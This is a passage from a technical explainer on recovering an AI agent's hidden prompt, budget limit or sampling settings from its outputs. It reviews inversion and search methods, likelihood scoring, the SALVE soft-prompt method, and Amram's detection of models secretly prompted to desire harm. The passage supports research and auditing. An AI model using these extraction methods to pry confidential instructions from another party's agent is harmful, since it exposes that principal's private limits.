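where w_i is the matrix row for that token and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Subtracting the log probability of a reference token r removes Z:

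log p_i − log p_r = (w_i − w_r) · h

The right-hand side is linear in h, so D of these differences determine h up to a fixed linear transformation, as long as the rows for the chosen tokens aren't redundant. Since h determines every probability in the list, the whole list lies in a D-dimensional space, and a linear map can compress it without loss. GPT-3.5 Turbo's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, but D is only about 4,600 by an outside estimate. In practice, Nazir and colleagues used D + 100 randomly chosen tokens because some rows are nearly redundant.

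Later steps help because a model's reply tends to echo its prompt. In one example, the inverter recovered the word "afraid" only after the word "fear" had appeared in the reply. With a single step, PILS recovered 24% of ordinary instructions to Llama 2 Chat exactly, close to what Morris and colleagues had achieved. This rose to 51% with an inverter trained on 32 steps and tested on 64.

The largest gain was on coding requests, a kind of prompt outside the training data. PILS recovered 60% of them exactly, compared with 17% for an earlier method that used only text and 8% for the best earlier method based on probabilities. With a single step, PILS recovered only 3%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the additional steps.

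PILS did worse on other tests. It exactly recovered 13% of the conversational requests that Anthropic had collected for safety research. It also did worse on the newer Llama 3 Instruct, where an inverter trained on 16 steps and tested on 32 recovered 22% of the coding requests, compared with 57% for Llama 2 Chat. The researchers suspect that Llama 3's more thorough post-training makes it harder to invert.

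PILS reconstructed system messages much less accurately than ordinary instructions. Its token F1 was 38 on a public collection of role descriptions and 34 on prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, compared with 89 on ordinary instructions. Further training on 50 examples of each kind raised the scores to 51 and 44. Common words such as "you" and "the" count towards token F1, so a reconstruction can score in this range without recovering any specific instruction.

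Nazir and colleagues attribute the drop to post-training that discourages models from revealing system messages. That may be part of the cause, but system messages also tend to be longer than the instructions the inverter was trained on, and to contain several requirements at once. The researchers expect a large, realistic collection of system prompts to improve the results considerably, which suggests that the inverter's unfamiliarity with such prompts was also a problem.

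### Inversion from text alone

A counterparty normally has only text. Morris and colleagues' text-only result of zero came from one reply per prompt, and more replies help. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) gave their inverter, output2prompt, 64 replies to the same hidden prompt. It exactly recovered 21% of instructions to Llama-2 Chat and 41% for the pretrained model. It needed only 30,000 training prompts, and increasing the replies from 64 to 256 hardly improved recovery.

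To reconstruct system prompts, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov collected 64 short answers to ordinary questions about the assistant and its uses. They argue that an imitator doesn't need the exact prompt, because one with a similar overall meaning is enough to clone most applications. This is reasonable for someone copying a cooking assistant, but less so for a seller who needs one particular number from the prompt.

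In November 2025, Ye, Hu and colleagues, in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, used the target model itself to reconstruct prompts from its outputs. They reasoned that a model that maps prompts to outputs must already represent the connection between them internally. Feeding a reply back into the model and asking for the prompt works badly because sampling adds noise, so they trained a small encoder to turn replies into vectors in the model's internal space. The unchanged model then wrote out a prompt from those vectors.

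The encoder was trained in two stages. It first learned to give similar vectors to different replies from the same prompt, then learned from pairs of replies and true prompts. The method matched output2prompt with 20 to 30% as much training data. On Llama-2 Chat, it recovered 10% of user prompts exactly from a single reply, averaged over eight datasets, compared with 4% for output2prompt.

The method recovered only two of 500 system prompts exactly (0.4%), but GPT-4o judged 94% of the reconstructions to be similar to the originals. These figures are compatible because a paraphrase isn't an exact match. However, GPT-3.5 had written all the system prompts used for training and testing from the names and descriptions of GPT Store apps, so the encoder could learn the usual form of such prompts. A purchasing agent's private instructions might not follow that form.

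The most recent text-only method needs a single reply and no access to the target model's parameters. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a backward model, which predicts each token from the ones after it. They generated the training text by starting the target model from each token in its vocabulary, then refined the backward model on 400 real prompts of about 25 to 30 tokens. To invert a reply, the backward model processes it in reverse and continues until it has generated a prompt.

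On the small model Qwen3-0.6B, PTP scored 65 out of 100 for token-by-token matches, compared with 25 for a version of output2prompt trained on the same target. Output2prompt scored slightly higher on measures that allow words to shift position and on measures of overall meaning. When Suhail and colleagues applied the same PTP inverter to replies from Llama 2, its token score fell to 17, but its score for similarity of meaning was almost unchanged at 84.

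Studies disagree on whether post-training protects a prompt. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov found prompts much easier to reconstruct from the pretrained Llama 2 than from the chat version. Nazir and colleagues explain that pretrained models tend to repeat their prompts verbatim, whereas chat models paraphrase. Suhail and colleagues found the opposite on Qwen, with a token score of 65 for the chat model and 35 for the pretrained one. A single reply from a chat model may reveal more about the prompt because it usually stays on the question, but nobody has tested this explanation.

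### Searching for the exact prompt

An observer with the model's parameters can search for the prompt directly. *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) describes a search algorithm called SODA. Discrete tokens can't be adjusted gradually, so SODA starts with a weighted mixture of all tokens at each position in the prompt. It adjusts the weights to bring the model's output closer to the observed output, and regularly checks whether the highest-weighted tokens form a prompt that reproduces the observed output.

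The team mostly tested SODA on a model with 33 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They used prompts of one to ten random tokens. SODA recovered 79.5% of the prompts exactly when given the full list of probabilities for one output token, but only 3.6% when given 25 tokens of text and no probabilities.

This method works with only a small part of the probability list. In a test on prompts of up to three tokens, recovery was 92% with the 100 highest of the 50,257 probabilities for a single output token, and almost 100% with the full list. Morris and colleagues had found that their inverter did poorly until it had nearly the whole list. But it had been trained on complete lists, so it may have failed on partial ones because they were unfamiliar, even if they contained enough information.

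SODA recovered natural language more easily than random tokens. It recovered 96% of short extracts from children's stories, which the model had been trained on, and 88% of extracts from Reddit. With a hundred restarts, the longest prompt it recovered had 17 tokens. It recovered none of the realistic messages of 15 to 24 tokens containing made-up personal data exactly.

SODA also struggled with larger vocabularies. On a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, it recovered 42% of inputs made of five random tokens, 3% of those with seven and none with ten. The buyer's order to pay at most $200 and keep that limit confidential, which is only part of the prompt, would be close to the longest input SODA could recover.

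### Many prompts, one output

Longer searches wouldn't fully solve the problem, because different prompts can often produce the same text. Mathematicians call an inverse problem without a unique solution ill-posed. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3-1" and "1+1", which both produce the answer 2. If the buyer's agent would reject a $210 quote in the same words whether its limit was $200 or $150, the likelihood ratio between those limits would be 1, and the message wouldn't change the seller's beliefs about which was more likely.

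Skapars and colleagues measured how common such coincidences are by counting the cases in which SODA found a prompt that reproduced the observed text but was not the original. The hidden prompts had at most three tokens.

| Output text available | Matching prompts that were wrong |
|---|---|
| 1 token | 98% |
| 10 tokens | 49% |
| 25 tokens | 15% |
| 50 tokens | 0% |

When SODA also had the two highest probabilities at each step, it made no wrong matches at any length. This fits a theoretical result the paper cites, that different prompts lead to different internal representations, but picking a single token at each step discards most of that difference. Fifty tokens of text were enough for these very short prompts, but a prompt of several hundred tokens has vastly more alternatives to rule out.

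Many of those rival prompts are unreadable. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues' gibberish prompts, for example, elicit the same behaviour as ordinary ones. In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the usual search, which takes an answer a and looks for the question q that maximises P(a | q). Readable questions are a tiny fraction of all possible token strings, so some meaningless string will often make the answer more probable than the true question does.

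They propose restoring the prior, P(q), which is the probability that someone would write question q, as estimated by a language model. The search should then favour questions with a high value of P(a | q) × P(q), which is proportional to the posterior, P(q | a).

BayesPrompt samples from the posterior instead of searching for the single most probable question. It starts from a readable question written by a model trained to infer questions from answers. At each step, it proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a token or two, and accepts the change with a probability that depends on how much better or worse the new question fits. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution too large to list. If run for long enough, it visits each question in proportion to its posterior probability.

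In August 2026, Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested BayesPrompt on 371 question-and-answer pairs with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama. Rival optimisers started from random text returned strings of code fragments and mixed languages, while BayesPrompt's questions were mostly readable. A language model judged BayesPrompt's question the most plausible source of the answer in 329 cases. Adding the prior to an ordinary optimiser wasn't enough by itself, but the optimiser came much closer when it also started from the backward model's question.

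A reconstructed question can be readable and still wrong. For the answer "Sebastian Vettel", the true question asked who won the 2018 French Grand Prix in Formula 1, but BayesPrompt produced one about the most professional racing driver of the century. A closer match could hardly be expected, since a driver's name contains almost no information about a particular race. The tests measured fluency and plausibility, not closeness to the true question. They also kept only the last sample from each run, so they don't show whether the method gives realistic probabilities to rival questions. A seller uncertain between $150 and $200 would want those probabilities.

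*GPT, But Backwards* shows how much the prior can contribute. Skapars and colleagues trained inverters on different kinds of text and gave each one 25 tokens of output. The inverter trained on children's stories exactly recovered 29% of story extracts, 10% of Reddit extracts and 0.2% of random strings. Much of the inverter's accuracy therefore comes from prior knowledge of what prompts usually look like. A seller could use a much narrower prior by writing out a few plausible instructions and choosing among them.

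### What each method needs

The published success rates come from observers with very different access.

| Method | What it observes | What else it needs | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All probabilities at one step | 2.33 million example prompts | 27% (pretrained Llama-2 7B) |
| PILS (Nazir and colleagues) | Some of the probabilities at up to 64 steps | About 2 million example prompts | 51% of instructions, 60% of coding requests (Llama 2 Chat) |
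| output2prompt (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov) | 64 text replies | 30,000 example prompts | 21% (Llama-2 Chat) |
| Ye and colleagues | One text reply, or eight for system prompts | The model's parameters | 10% of user prompts, 0.4% of system prompts |
| SODA (Skapars and colleagues) | Probabilities or text | The model's parameters and the prompt's length | 79.5% with probabilities, 3.6% with text (up to ten random tokens) |

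Most counterparties can't use the first two methods, because only the agent's operator receives its token probabilities. The seller can get probabilities from its own copy of the model, but only for prompts the seller supplies, so they aren't observations of the buyer's agent.

The seller could use the text-only methods. Ye and colleagues' method requires an open model. If the model is closed, the seller can still collect enough sample replies to train an inverter like output2prompt, provided that its copy behaves like the buyer's. A mismatch between the two affects text-based inverters less. When both inverters were trained on Llama 2 and tested on a Mistral model, output2prompt had a token F1 score of 61, whereas a version of PILS had 38.

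Reconstructing a prompt from a real negotiation is still harder than in any of these experiments. A buyer's agent might send only five or ten messages, each replying to a different offer and perhaps drawing on tool results the seller can't see. In output2prompt's tests on user prompts, the 64 replies were independent samples from one fixed prompt, and in Ye and colleagues' system-prompt tests, the eight replies answered questions the researchers had chosen. The hidden prompts also weren't bargaining instructions. This evidence suggests a seller might learn what kind of instructions the agent has, but shouldn't rely on an inverter to recover the buyer's limit.

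### Inferring the sampling settings

The same approach can recover an agent's sampling settings. The software applies a temperature T by dividing each token's score u by T before the scores become probabilities:

p_i = exp(u_i / T) / Σ exp(u_j / T)

A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a temperature above 1 spreads it more evenly. Two other common settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

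The early paper *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) inferred these settings by asking questions with many almost equally likely answers, repeating each one many times. If a model is asked to name any letter of the alphabet but only ever names ten, a cut-off has probably removed the rest. A top-k rule leaves the same number of answers to every such question, while a top-p rule leaves more when the choice is wider, so comparing questions with different numbers of likely answers can distinguish them.

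Ippolito and colleagues estimated k for values from 1 to 500, with an average error between 0.9 and 2.3, depending on the model. When asked to roll a twenty-sided die, ChatGPT gave only 14 of the 20 numbers. They estimated its top-p setting at 0.81, the average of estimates from four questions that ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. They couldn't check this figure, and it describes a ChatGPT version from the winter of 2022–23.

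*Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) extended the approach to temperature by comparing the probabilities an interface reports with how often tokens appear in repeated samples. This took as many as 10,000 queries, and a counterparty can't return to the same point in a negotiation thousands of times.

A newer method, described in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (Mikhaylovskiy, 2026), estimates the temperature used to generate a text from only that text and a copy of the model. It finds the temperature that makes the text most probable, which is the one at which the scores of the text's tokens add up to their expected total under the model. The method worked well when the same model had written the text, and reasonably well between related models in the Qwen, Llama and Granite families. For some other pairs, often involving Gemma or Phi models, the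 estimate had little or no connection to the true temperature.

Temperature estimation also fails at low temperatures, because the model then produces the same text at many settings. Mikhaylovskiy calls this part of the problem ill-posed. An estimate near 1 is not very informative by itself, because estimates for human writing range from 0.92 for Python code to 1.10 for jokes.

Each test text was generated from a single random token, with no hidden instructions. A negotiating agent's instructions would probably distort the temperature estimate. If the buyer has been prompted to haggle in an unusual style, a copy of the model without that prompt will assign its words a low probability, and the temperature estimate may come out too high as a result. The seller would need a good guess at the instructions before it could trust the estimate.

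## Scoring candidate instructions against what the agent wrote

To infer the buyer's prompt, the seller in the headphone example can list a few instructions a consumer might plausibly give, then use a copy of the agent's underlying model to calculate how probable the agent's messages would be under each one.

### Using a model to supply the likelihood

With two candidate instructions, A and B, Bayes' rule is easiest to use in the form of odds:

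P(A | x) / P(B | x) = [P(x | A) / P(x | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

After reading the agent's text x, the seller updates its odds on A over B by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio.

To find P(x | A), the seller gives a copy of the model instruction A and the conversation so far. Instead of letting the copy write a reply, the seller feeds in the agent's actual reply and records the probability of each token. The product of these is the probability of the whole reply. Such products are tiny, so researchers add logarithms instead:

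log P(x | A) = log P(t₁ | A) + log P(t₂ | A, t₁) + log P(t₃ | A, t₁, t₂) + …

Subtracting the same sum for B gives the log-likelihood ratio. A positive value favours A, and with natural logarithms each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) uses this difference to rank lists of numbers, scoring each list once under a neutral system prompt and once under a prompt about a favourite animal.

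The seller can add up the log-likelihood ratios from several replies, as long as it scores each reply given the history before it. Suppose some consumers need headphones for a flight tonight and tell their agents to close the deal today. A seller that knew this could hold out for full price. From experience, the seller thinks 10% of buyers give this instruction, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. After several messages, the log-likelihood ratios add up to 3. Since e³ is about 20, the odds rise to 20 to 9, a probability of about 69%.

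If the evidence is half as strong as the model's score suggests, the correct total is 1.5. The likelihood ratio is then about 4.5, which gives odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33%. A seller that believed the first figure would hold out against a buyer who probably has plenty of time.

### The best possible test

The seller can make two kinds of error. It can hold out against an unhurried buyer and lose the sale, or give a discount to someone who would have paid full price tonight. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved that the test with the fewest errors of one kind, for a given rate of the other, compares the likelihood ratio with a threshold.

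Suppose the seller is willing to mistake 5% of unhurried buyers for hurried ones. A test is a set of transcripts on which the seller concludes that the buyer is in a hurry, and an unhurried buyer must have a 5% chance of producing one of them. Take the set chosen by likelihood ratio and any rival set with the same 5% chance, and remove the transcripts they share. An unhurried buyer is equally likely to produce a transcript from either remainder. But all the transcripts left in the first set have ratios above the threshold, and none of those left in the rival set do. A hurried buyer is therefore more likely to produce a transcript in the first set, so the rival test misses more hurried buyers.

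This holds at every error rate, so no other score can have a higher AUC. The choice of threshold still depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Neyman and Pearson compared this choice to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. They saw a test as a rule for keeping errors rare in the long run, and did not expect it to show whether a particular hypothesis was true. To get a probability for this particular buyer, the seller also needs the prior.

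The theorem assumes that the observer knows the true probability of the text under both hypotheses. For an AI agent, those probabilities come from the model that wrote the text, run with the actual candidate prompts and the same sampling settings. A seller with that model and both prompts has the best possible test. No test based on another model, a paraphrased prompt or a perceptive reader can do better.

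Sellers will rarely be in that position. Neyman and Pearson called a hypothesis simple if it fixes every probability, as "the agent has exactly this prompt" does, and composite if it leaves something open. "The agent has an order to close today" is composite because the order could have any wording and come with any budget or tone. With composite hypotheses, there may be no single test that is best against every alternative.

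Even the best test can be weak. In the earlier example, "Unfortunately" had an 11% chance of opening the buyer's reply under a $200 limit and a 14% chance under a $190 limit. If the true limit is $190 and the seller checks only whether each reply opens with that word, each reply adds about 0.004 on average to the log-likelihood ratio. This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures how quickly evidence builds up. At this rate, the log-likelihood ratio would take around 700 replies to reach 3. Whole messages contain more evidence than one word, but the same calculation applies.

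### Hidden intentions in ordinary answers

An observer who lacks the generating model, or doesn't know the exact prompts, needs a substitute. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested whether a pretrained model could serve as one, given only a short description of each candidate. This might work because, according to one theory, post-training mostly selects and refines a character that the pretrained model has already learned from human writing. If so, the pretrained model should already contain information about how an assistant with a particular secret would write.

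The main experiments used Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In a system prompt, Amram told the post-trained version that it secretly desired to harm the user, but that it should be helpful, harmless and honest because the situation offered no opportunity for harm. The model then gave four answers to each of 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. Amram also collected answers from the same model with only its default system message.

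Amram filtered both sets to remove overt clues. A word filter deleted answers containing terms such as "harm", "secret" or "revenge", and another copy of Olmo removed any answer that seemed harmful or unlike an ordinary assistant's. About 1,030 of the 1,200 answers in each set remained. The secretly harmful model doesn't seem to have misbehaved anyway, since it gave harmful answers no more often than the unprompted model when given easy chances to do harm.

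Amram scored each answer by measuring the probability that the pretrained Olmo assigned to it in a plain transcript. A header at the top of the transcript described the assistant under one hypothesis. A second header described an ordinary assistant. The method needs no training or labelled examples.

With the pretrained model, scoring a single answer gave an AUC of only 0.62. When Amram added up the ratios from 30 answers to different questions, the AUC was 0.94. The generating model, scoring with the real prompts, reached 0.97 from one answer, so the pretrained model was using only part of the available evidence.

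The comparison was with prompted classifiers, post-trained models that see both candidate prompts and pick the one behind an answer. Over 30 answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.48, about the same as guessing. Olmo itself scored 0.36, so it leaned towards the wrong prompt. The classifiers' difficulty is understandable, because the secretly harmful model's answers could look harmless. One advised a student to speak privately with a group member who wasn't doing any work and to agree on a fair solution.

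Other pairs of prompts gave mixed results. Some models were prompted to love owls, eagles or trains and to express that love in their answers, and one was given a secret wish to become the user's closest friend. The figures are AUCs over 30 responses.

| Hidden prompts | Responses | Pretrained model | Better of the two classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or none | Text | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm or secret friend | Text | 0.88 | 0.64 |
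| Owls or none | Text | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Owls or trains | Text | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Owls or eagles | Text | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Owls or trains | Numbers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| Owls or eagles | Numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Secret harm or secret friend | Numbers | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The classifiers do well when the difference is visible. The owl-loving model used "I" in 56% of its answers, compared with 4% for the unprompted model, and Olmo could tell them apart perfectly. The results also depend on how carefully the researcher sets up the classifiers. An earlier version of the paper used telling owls from eagles in number sequences as its main example. After Amram corrected the classifiers by showing them the two candidates in both orders, they came close to the pretrained model on that test. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a stronger current model might detect more.

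In Alavi and Nozari's experiment, a model estimated the headphone buyer's budget by reading the transcripts, much as a prompted classifier would. The transcripts may therefore contain more evidence about the budget than the model found. Amram didn't test bargaining, so it is unknown whether likelihood scores would recover that evidence.

### What the score responds to

The AUC of 0.94 comes from comparing a model that had a special prompt with one that didn't. When Amram replaced the description of a harmful desire with one of an unspecified hidden intention, the new description separated the two models' answers just as well (0.95). But it also separated the owl-loving model's answers from the unprompted model's (1.00), although the owl prompt contains no hidden intention. In a direct comparison on Olmo, the owl-loving model's answers almost always scored higher on the hidden-intention description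 than the secretly harmful model's did.

Testing a generic hypothesis therefore mostly shows that some prompt exists. This doesn't help a seller, who already knows the buyer's agent has instructions.

The comparison between harm and friendship is more informative, because the two prompts differ only in the desire they describe. An AUC of 0.88 shows that the pretrained model picks up something about the content of the prompt. When the headers mentioned only a "hidden harmful" or "hidden benevolent" intention instead of describing a specific desire, the AUC dropped to 0.56 on Olmo, though it was 0.79 when Amram repeated the experiment with a Qwen model.

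Telling a model not to mention something can weaken the signal further. Amram told the animal-loving models to keep their animal out of their answers. The pretrained model could then barely tell owls from eagles in text (AUC 0.56), though it could still tell owls from trains (0.80). The generating model still separated owls from eagles easily. The headphone buyer's agent is similarly told to keep its limit confidential. Judging by these results, a seller using a pretrained model might still distinguish a bargain hunter from an audiophile, but would struggle to distinguish a $190 limit from a $200 one.

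### Several candidates, other wordings and other models

A seller will usually have more than two guesses to compare. Amram used the pretrained Olmo to score six candidates: no prompt, secret harm, secret friend, a secret love of owls, an open love of owls and a love of trains. The method chose the candidate that made the answers most probable. It was right 50% of the time with ten answers and 56% with thirty, compared with 17% for guessing. The Qwen version reached 70%. The prompted classifiers did no better than chance because they favoured "no prompt" for most answers, regardless of the source.

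This test had to exclude one candidate, a description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because it scored highest on any text from a post-trained model. A seller comparing several instructions has the same problem if one of them only describes how assistants normally write.

The wording of the seller's guess matters less than the wording of the real prompt. Amram rewrote the owl and train headers in three ways, including a bare statement of the assistant's favourite animal. With 30 answers, the AUC for owls against trains stayed between 0.87 and 1.00. Closely paraphrasing the hidden prompts also gave similar results to the originals. But on Olmo, hidden prompts that mentioned only a fascination or a favourite animal had a weaker effect on the answers, and the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.77. By analogy, an agent with strict instructions to close today might be easier to identify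 than one told only that closing today would be convenient.

Most commercial agents run on closed models, whose interfaces may not provide the probabilities this method needs, but a seller could still download a pretrained model from another developer to score the agent's answers. On Olmo's answers, the pretrained Qwen model separated secret harm from no prompt with an AUC of 0.82. The post-trained Qwen model reached only 0.61, even though it had the exact system prompts. On Qwen's answers, the pretrained Olmo model did about as well as the pretrained Qwen model.

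Amram suggests that pretrained models resemble one another because they learn from similar text, while post-training differs between developers. The pretrained models' advantage was less consistent on the harder comparison. When comparing harm with friendship in Qwen's answers, the pretrained Olmo scored 0.68 and the post-trained Olmo 0.66. All of these models have about 7 billion parameters, so the tests don't show whether a small pretrained model would work on text from a much larger commercial one.

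A seller that has the same post-trained model as the agent and a good guess at the prompt should therefore use that model as the scorer. If it has only models from a different family, a pretrained one seems safer.

Like inversion, scoring is also limited by the number of messages available. These tests pooled answers to 30 separate questions. With only ten answers, the AUC for distinguishing secret harm from no prompt was about 0.8. All of the hidden intentions came from system prompts, and objectives trained into a model may be harder to find.

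### How far to trust a score

Even if a score has a high AUC, the seller may not be able to put it straight into Bayes' rule, because AUC depends only on how the scores rank the responses. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the AUC unchanged but would change the posterior enormously.

A score is calibrated if its size matches the strength of the evidence. Amram tested this by fitting a curve to the scores of answers whose true prompts were known:

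P(A | Λ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aΛ + b))

Here Λ is the score, and A and B are equally likely beforehand. A calibrated score has a = 1 and b = 0. If a is below 1, the score overstates the evidence.

For the generating model with the real prompts, *a* was between 0.9 and 1.4, so its scores were roughly right. For the pretrained model, *a* ranged from 0.11 to 0.75 and was typically around 0.3. The comparison of secret harm against no prompt, which had the headline AUC of 0.94, had an *a* of 0.19.

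At the typical value of 0.3, the seller's score of 3 for the instruction to close today would count as 0.9. The probability would then rise from 10% to about 21%, not 69%. At 0.19, the probability would reach only 16%.

These figures leave out b, which can matter even more. When Amram added up 30 answers, b was −2.1 for secret harm against no prompt and +3.5 for owls against trains in text. One of the two headers made almost any answer more probable, whichever prompt produced it, so a positive total can be evidence for the other hypothesis.

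The damage shows up in the log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.693. For secret harm against no prompt, the raw sums over 30 answers scored 2.115, which is worse than ignoring the evidence and always answering 50%.

The observer can correct this by prompting a copy of the agent's model with each hypothesis and fitting a and b to the scores of the copy's answers. Amram fitted the correction on half of the questions and applied it to the other half, which reduced the log loss from 2.115 to 0.349. The best possible correction would have reduced it to 0.298. The method needs only samples, so a seller could use it with a closed model.

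The correction has to be fitted on the same model and the same pair of hypotheses it will be used for. When Amram fitted it on answers from the other model family, the corrected scores still overstated the evidence tenfold in some cases and understated it eightfold in others. Using a correction fitted on owls versus eagles to compare secret harm with no prompt gave a log loss of 0.90, again worse than ignoring the evidence.

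Amram describes the successful case as the most favorable one, because the copy was the exact model that had written the answers. The seller's copy would share the buyer's underlying model but probably not its budget, tools or tone. Prompting the copy to close the deal today would show how that instruction changes a generic buyer, but the real buyer could respond differently.

### Finding a prompt without a list of candidates

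Scoring can identify the right instruction only if it is among the candidates. If the consumer told the agent to avoid a particular brand and the seller never thought of that, scoring will still rank one of the wrong candidates first. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method called SALVE that finds its own candidate.

SALVE was developed to study subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, a "teacher" model prompted to love cats continues lists of random numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers may then start to name cats as its favourite animal. SALVE tries to recover the teacher's prompt from the numbers alone.

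The theory starts from the average surprise of the teacher's replies under a candidate prompt s:

L(s) = average of −log P(y | x, s) = H + D(s* ‖ s)

Here x is a question, y is the teacher's reply and s* is the true prompt. H measures how unpredictable the teacher's replies are even to someone who knows its prompt, so it doesn't depend on s. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the rate at which evidence builds up for s* over s. D is never negative and is zero when s = s*, so no prompt fits the data better than the true one.

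Hu and colleagues also extend an earlier proof about the internal states of language models to show that two different prompts almost never give exactly the same output probabilities. The true prompt is therefore almost certainly the only one that matches the full distribution of replies, though recovering it from a single reply is still an ill-posed problem.

The result assumes unlimited data, sampled at temperature 1 without cut-offs or filtering. Hu and colleagues point out that their experiments break these conditions. They had 10,000 replies per dataset, kept only those in the right format, and sometimes used sampling settings that exclude unlikely tokens. The proof also doesn't provide a way to find the best prompt among all possible texts.

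SALVE gets around this by first searching for a prompt made of vectors, which can be changed gradually, unlike words. A model converts each token of its prompt into a vector before processing it. SALVE puts 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt's would go and tunes them to maximize the probability the model assigns to the teacher's replies. Researchers call such a set of vectors a soft prompt.

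A soft prompt consists of vectors that people can't read, so SALVE prompts the same model to state its system prompt in words. This is a form of prompt extraction in which the observer controls the model. The first answer is often a generic line about being a helpful assistant, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that make a sample of the teacher's replies most probable.

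Hu and colleagues tested this on four animals, with five runs for each. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When they installed the recovered prompts in a model, it named the animal as its favourite 88% of the time, compared with 98% for the original prompts. LARGO, an older method that also puts soft prompts into words, succeeded in 17 runs.

Seven other methods never named the animal. Several found gibberish that fitted the data fairly well, like the unreadable prompts in earlier inversion research. Another had GPT-5.4-mini read examples and propose prompts, and its proposals were readable but generic. The same approach worked every time when the hidden prompt told the teacher to use only the digits 6 and 7. Like Amram's classifiers, GPT-5.4-mini found the hidden instruction only when it was visible in the text.

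SALVE's main weakness is confabulation, since a model that puts a soft prompt into words can add things that aren't there. In one experiment, Hu and colleagues used a prompt describing an extremely sycophantic assistant to select 25,000 pairs of replies from an existing collection. One prompt that SALVE recovered from this data described an assistant that offered only compliments, which is close to the truth, but also described it as very judgmental about carbs. A fluent answer can also get the main point wrong, as when LARGO used the owl-loving teacher's numbers to produce a description of an assistant inspired by the beauty of cats.

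A short prompt may also be unable to describe the underlying behaviour. Hu and colleagues created some teachers by altering the model's internal activity instead of giving it a prompt. SALVE named the right animal in only 22 of 108 runs. In another 36, it tried a prompt naming the animal but rejected it because other text fitted the data better.

A counterparty could hardly use SALVE during a negotiation, because it requires a model's parameters and the animal experiments used 10,000 replies from a teacher with a fixed prompt. It is more realistic for an auditor who has many outputs from one agent. Amram suggests combining the two approaches, using a method like SALVE to narrow down the possible objectives and then likelihood scores to compare them.

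## Updating beliefs from an agent's moves

The seller can also learn from what the headphone buyer's agent does, even when the wording of its messages doesn't help. The agent may hold its offer or raise it, and accept a price or walk away. Game theorists worked out how to learn from such moves decades before language models existed, and they also proved that this learning fails in some situations.

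### Types and the update rule

In the 1960s the economist John Harsanyi found a way to analyse games in which the players don't know one another's aims. In his model, each player has a type, meaning the private facts that determine how it plays, such as how much it values an item. Chance assigns the types before the game starts. Every player knows the odds of each type but sees only its own, and learns about the others from their moves.

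With an AI agent, the hidden instruction plays the role of the type. Let θ be a possible type, a₁ to aₜ the agent's moves so far, and hₛ the history before move s. Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | moves and history) ∝ P(θ) × P(a₁ | θ, h₁) × … × P(aₜ | θ, hₜ)

The posterior probability of a type θ is proportional to its prior times the probability of each observed move, given θ and everything that happened before that move. The seller's own moves drop out of the product because the seller chooses them without knowing the type, so they are equally probable under every θ. They still matter because they are part of the history the agent responds to.

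This is the same calculation as scoring candidate instructions against an agent's text, with moves in place of tokens. It discards any information in the wording, but it doesn't require token probabilities. The seller can give a copy of the underlying model each candidate limit in turn, replay the negotiation up to the same point, and count how often the copy holds its offer. With 100 runs per limit, each estimate will usually be within about ten percentage points of the copy's true rate.

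Economists normally get these probabilities from theory, by assuming that every type plays to its own best advantage. A language model may not play that way, so frequencies measured on a copy are probably a better guide, as long as the copy behaves like the agent.

### A buyer with one of two limits

Suppose the consumer now wants a cheaper pair. From experience, the seller thinks the agent's limit is equally likely to be $100 or $120. In each round the agent either holds its last offer or raises it. An agent with a $100 limit holds 60% of the time, and one with a $120 limit 30%.

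If the agent holds twice in a row, the probability that its limit is $100 becomes

(0.5 × 0.6²) / (0.5 × 0.6² + 0.5 × 0.3²) = 0.18 / 0.225 = 0.8

Each hold is twice as probable under the lower limit of $100, so it doubles the odds of that limit. Two holds raise the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 0.80. If the agent then raises its offer, the likelihood ratio for that move is 0.4 / 0.7, and the probability of a $100 limit falls to about 0.70.

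When the limit really is $100, each round adds about 0.19 on average to the log-likelihood ratio, so the total would reach 3 after about 16 rounds, compared with around 700 replies when the seller checked only for "Unfortunately". That is still a long negotiation, and a real agent's moves might depend less on its limit than these made-up rates do.

The update can change which price the seller should ask for. Say the headphones cost the seller $90 and it has to name a final price. A price of $100 earns $10 from either buyer, while $120 earns $30, but only if the buyer's limit is $120. At even odds, asking for $120 earns $15 on average, so the seller should ask for $120. After two holds, the chance of a $120 limit is only 20%, so asking for $120 earns $6 on average and the seller should ask for $100.

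### When different buyers act alike

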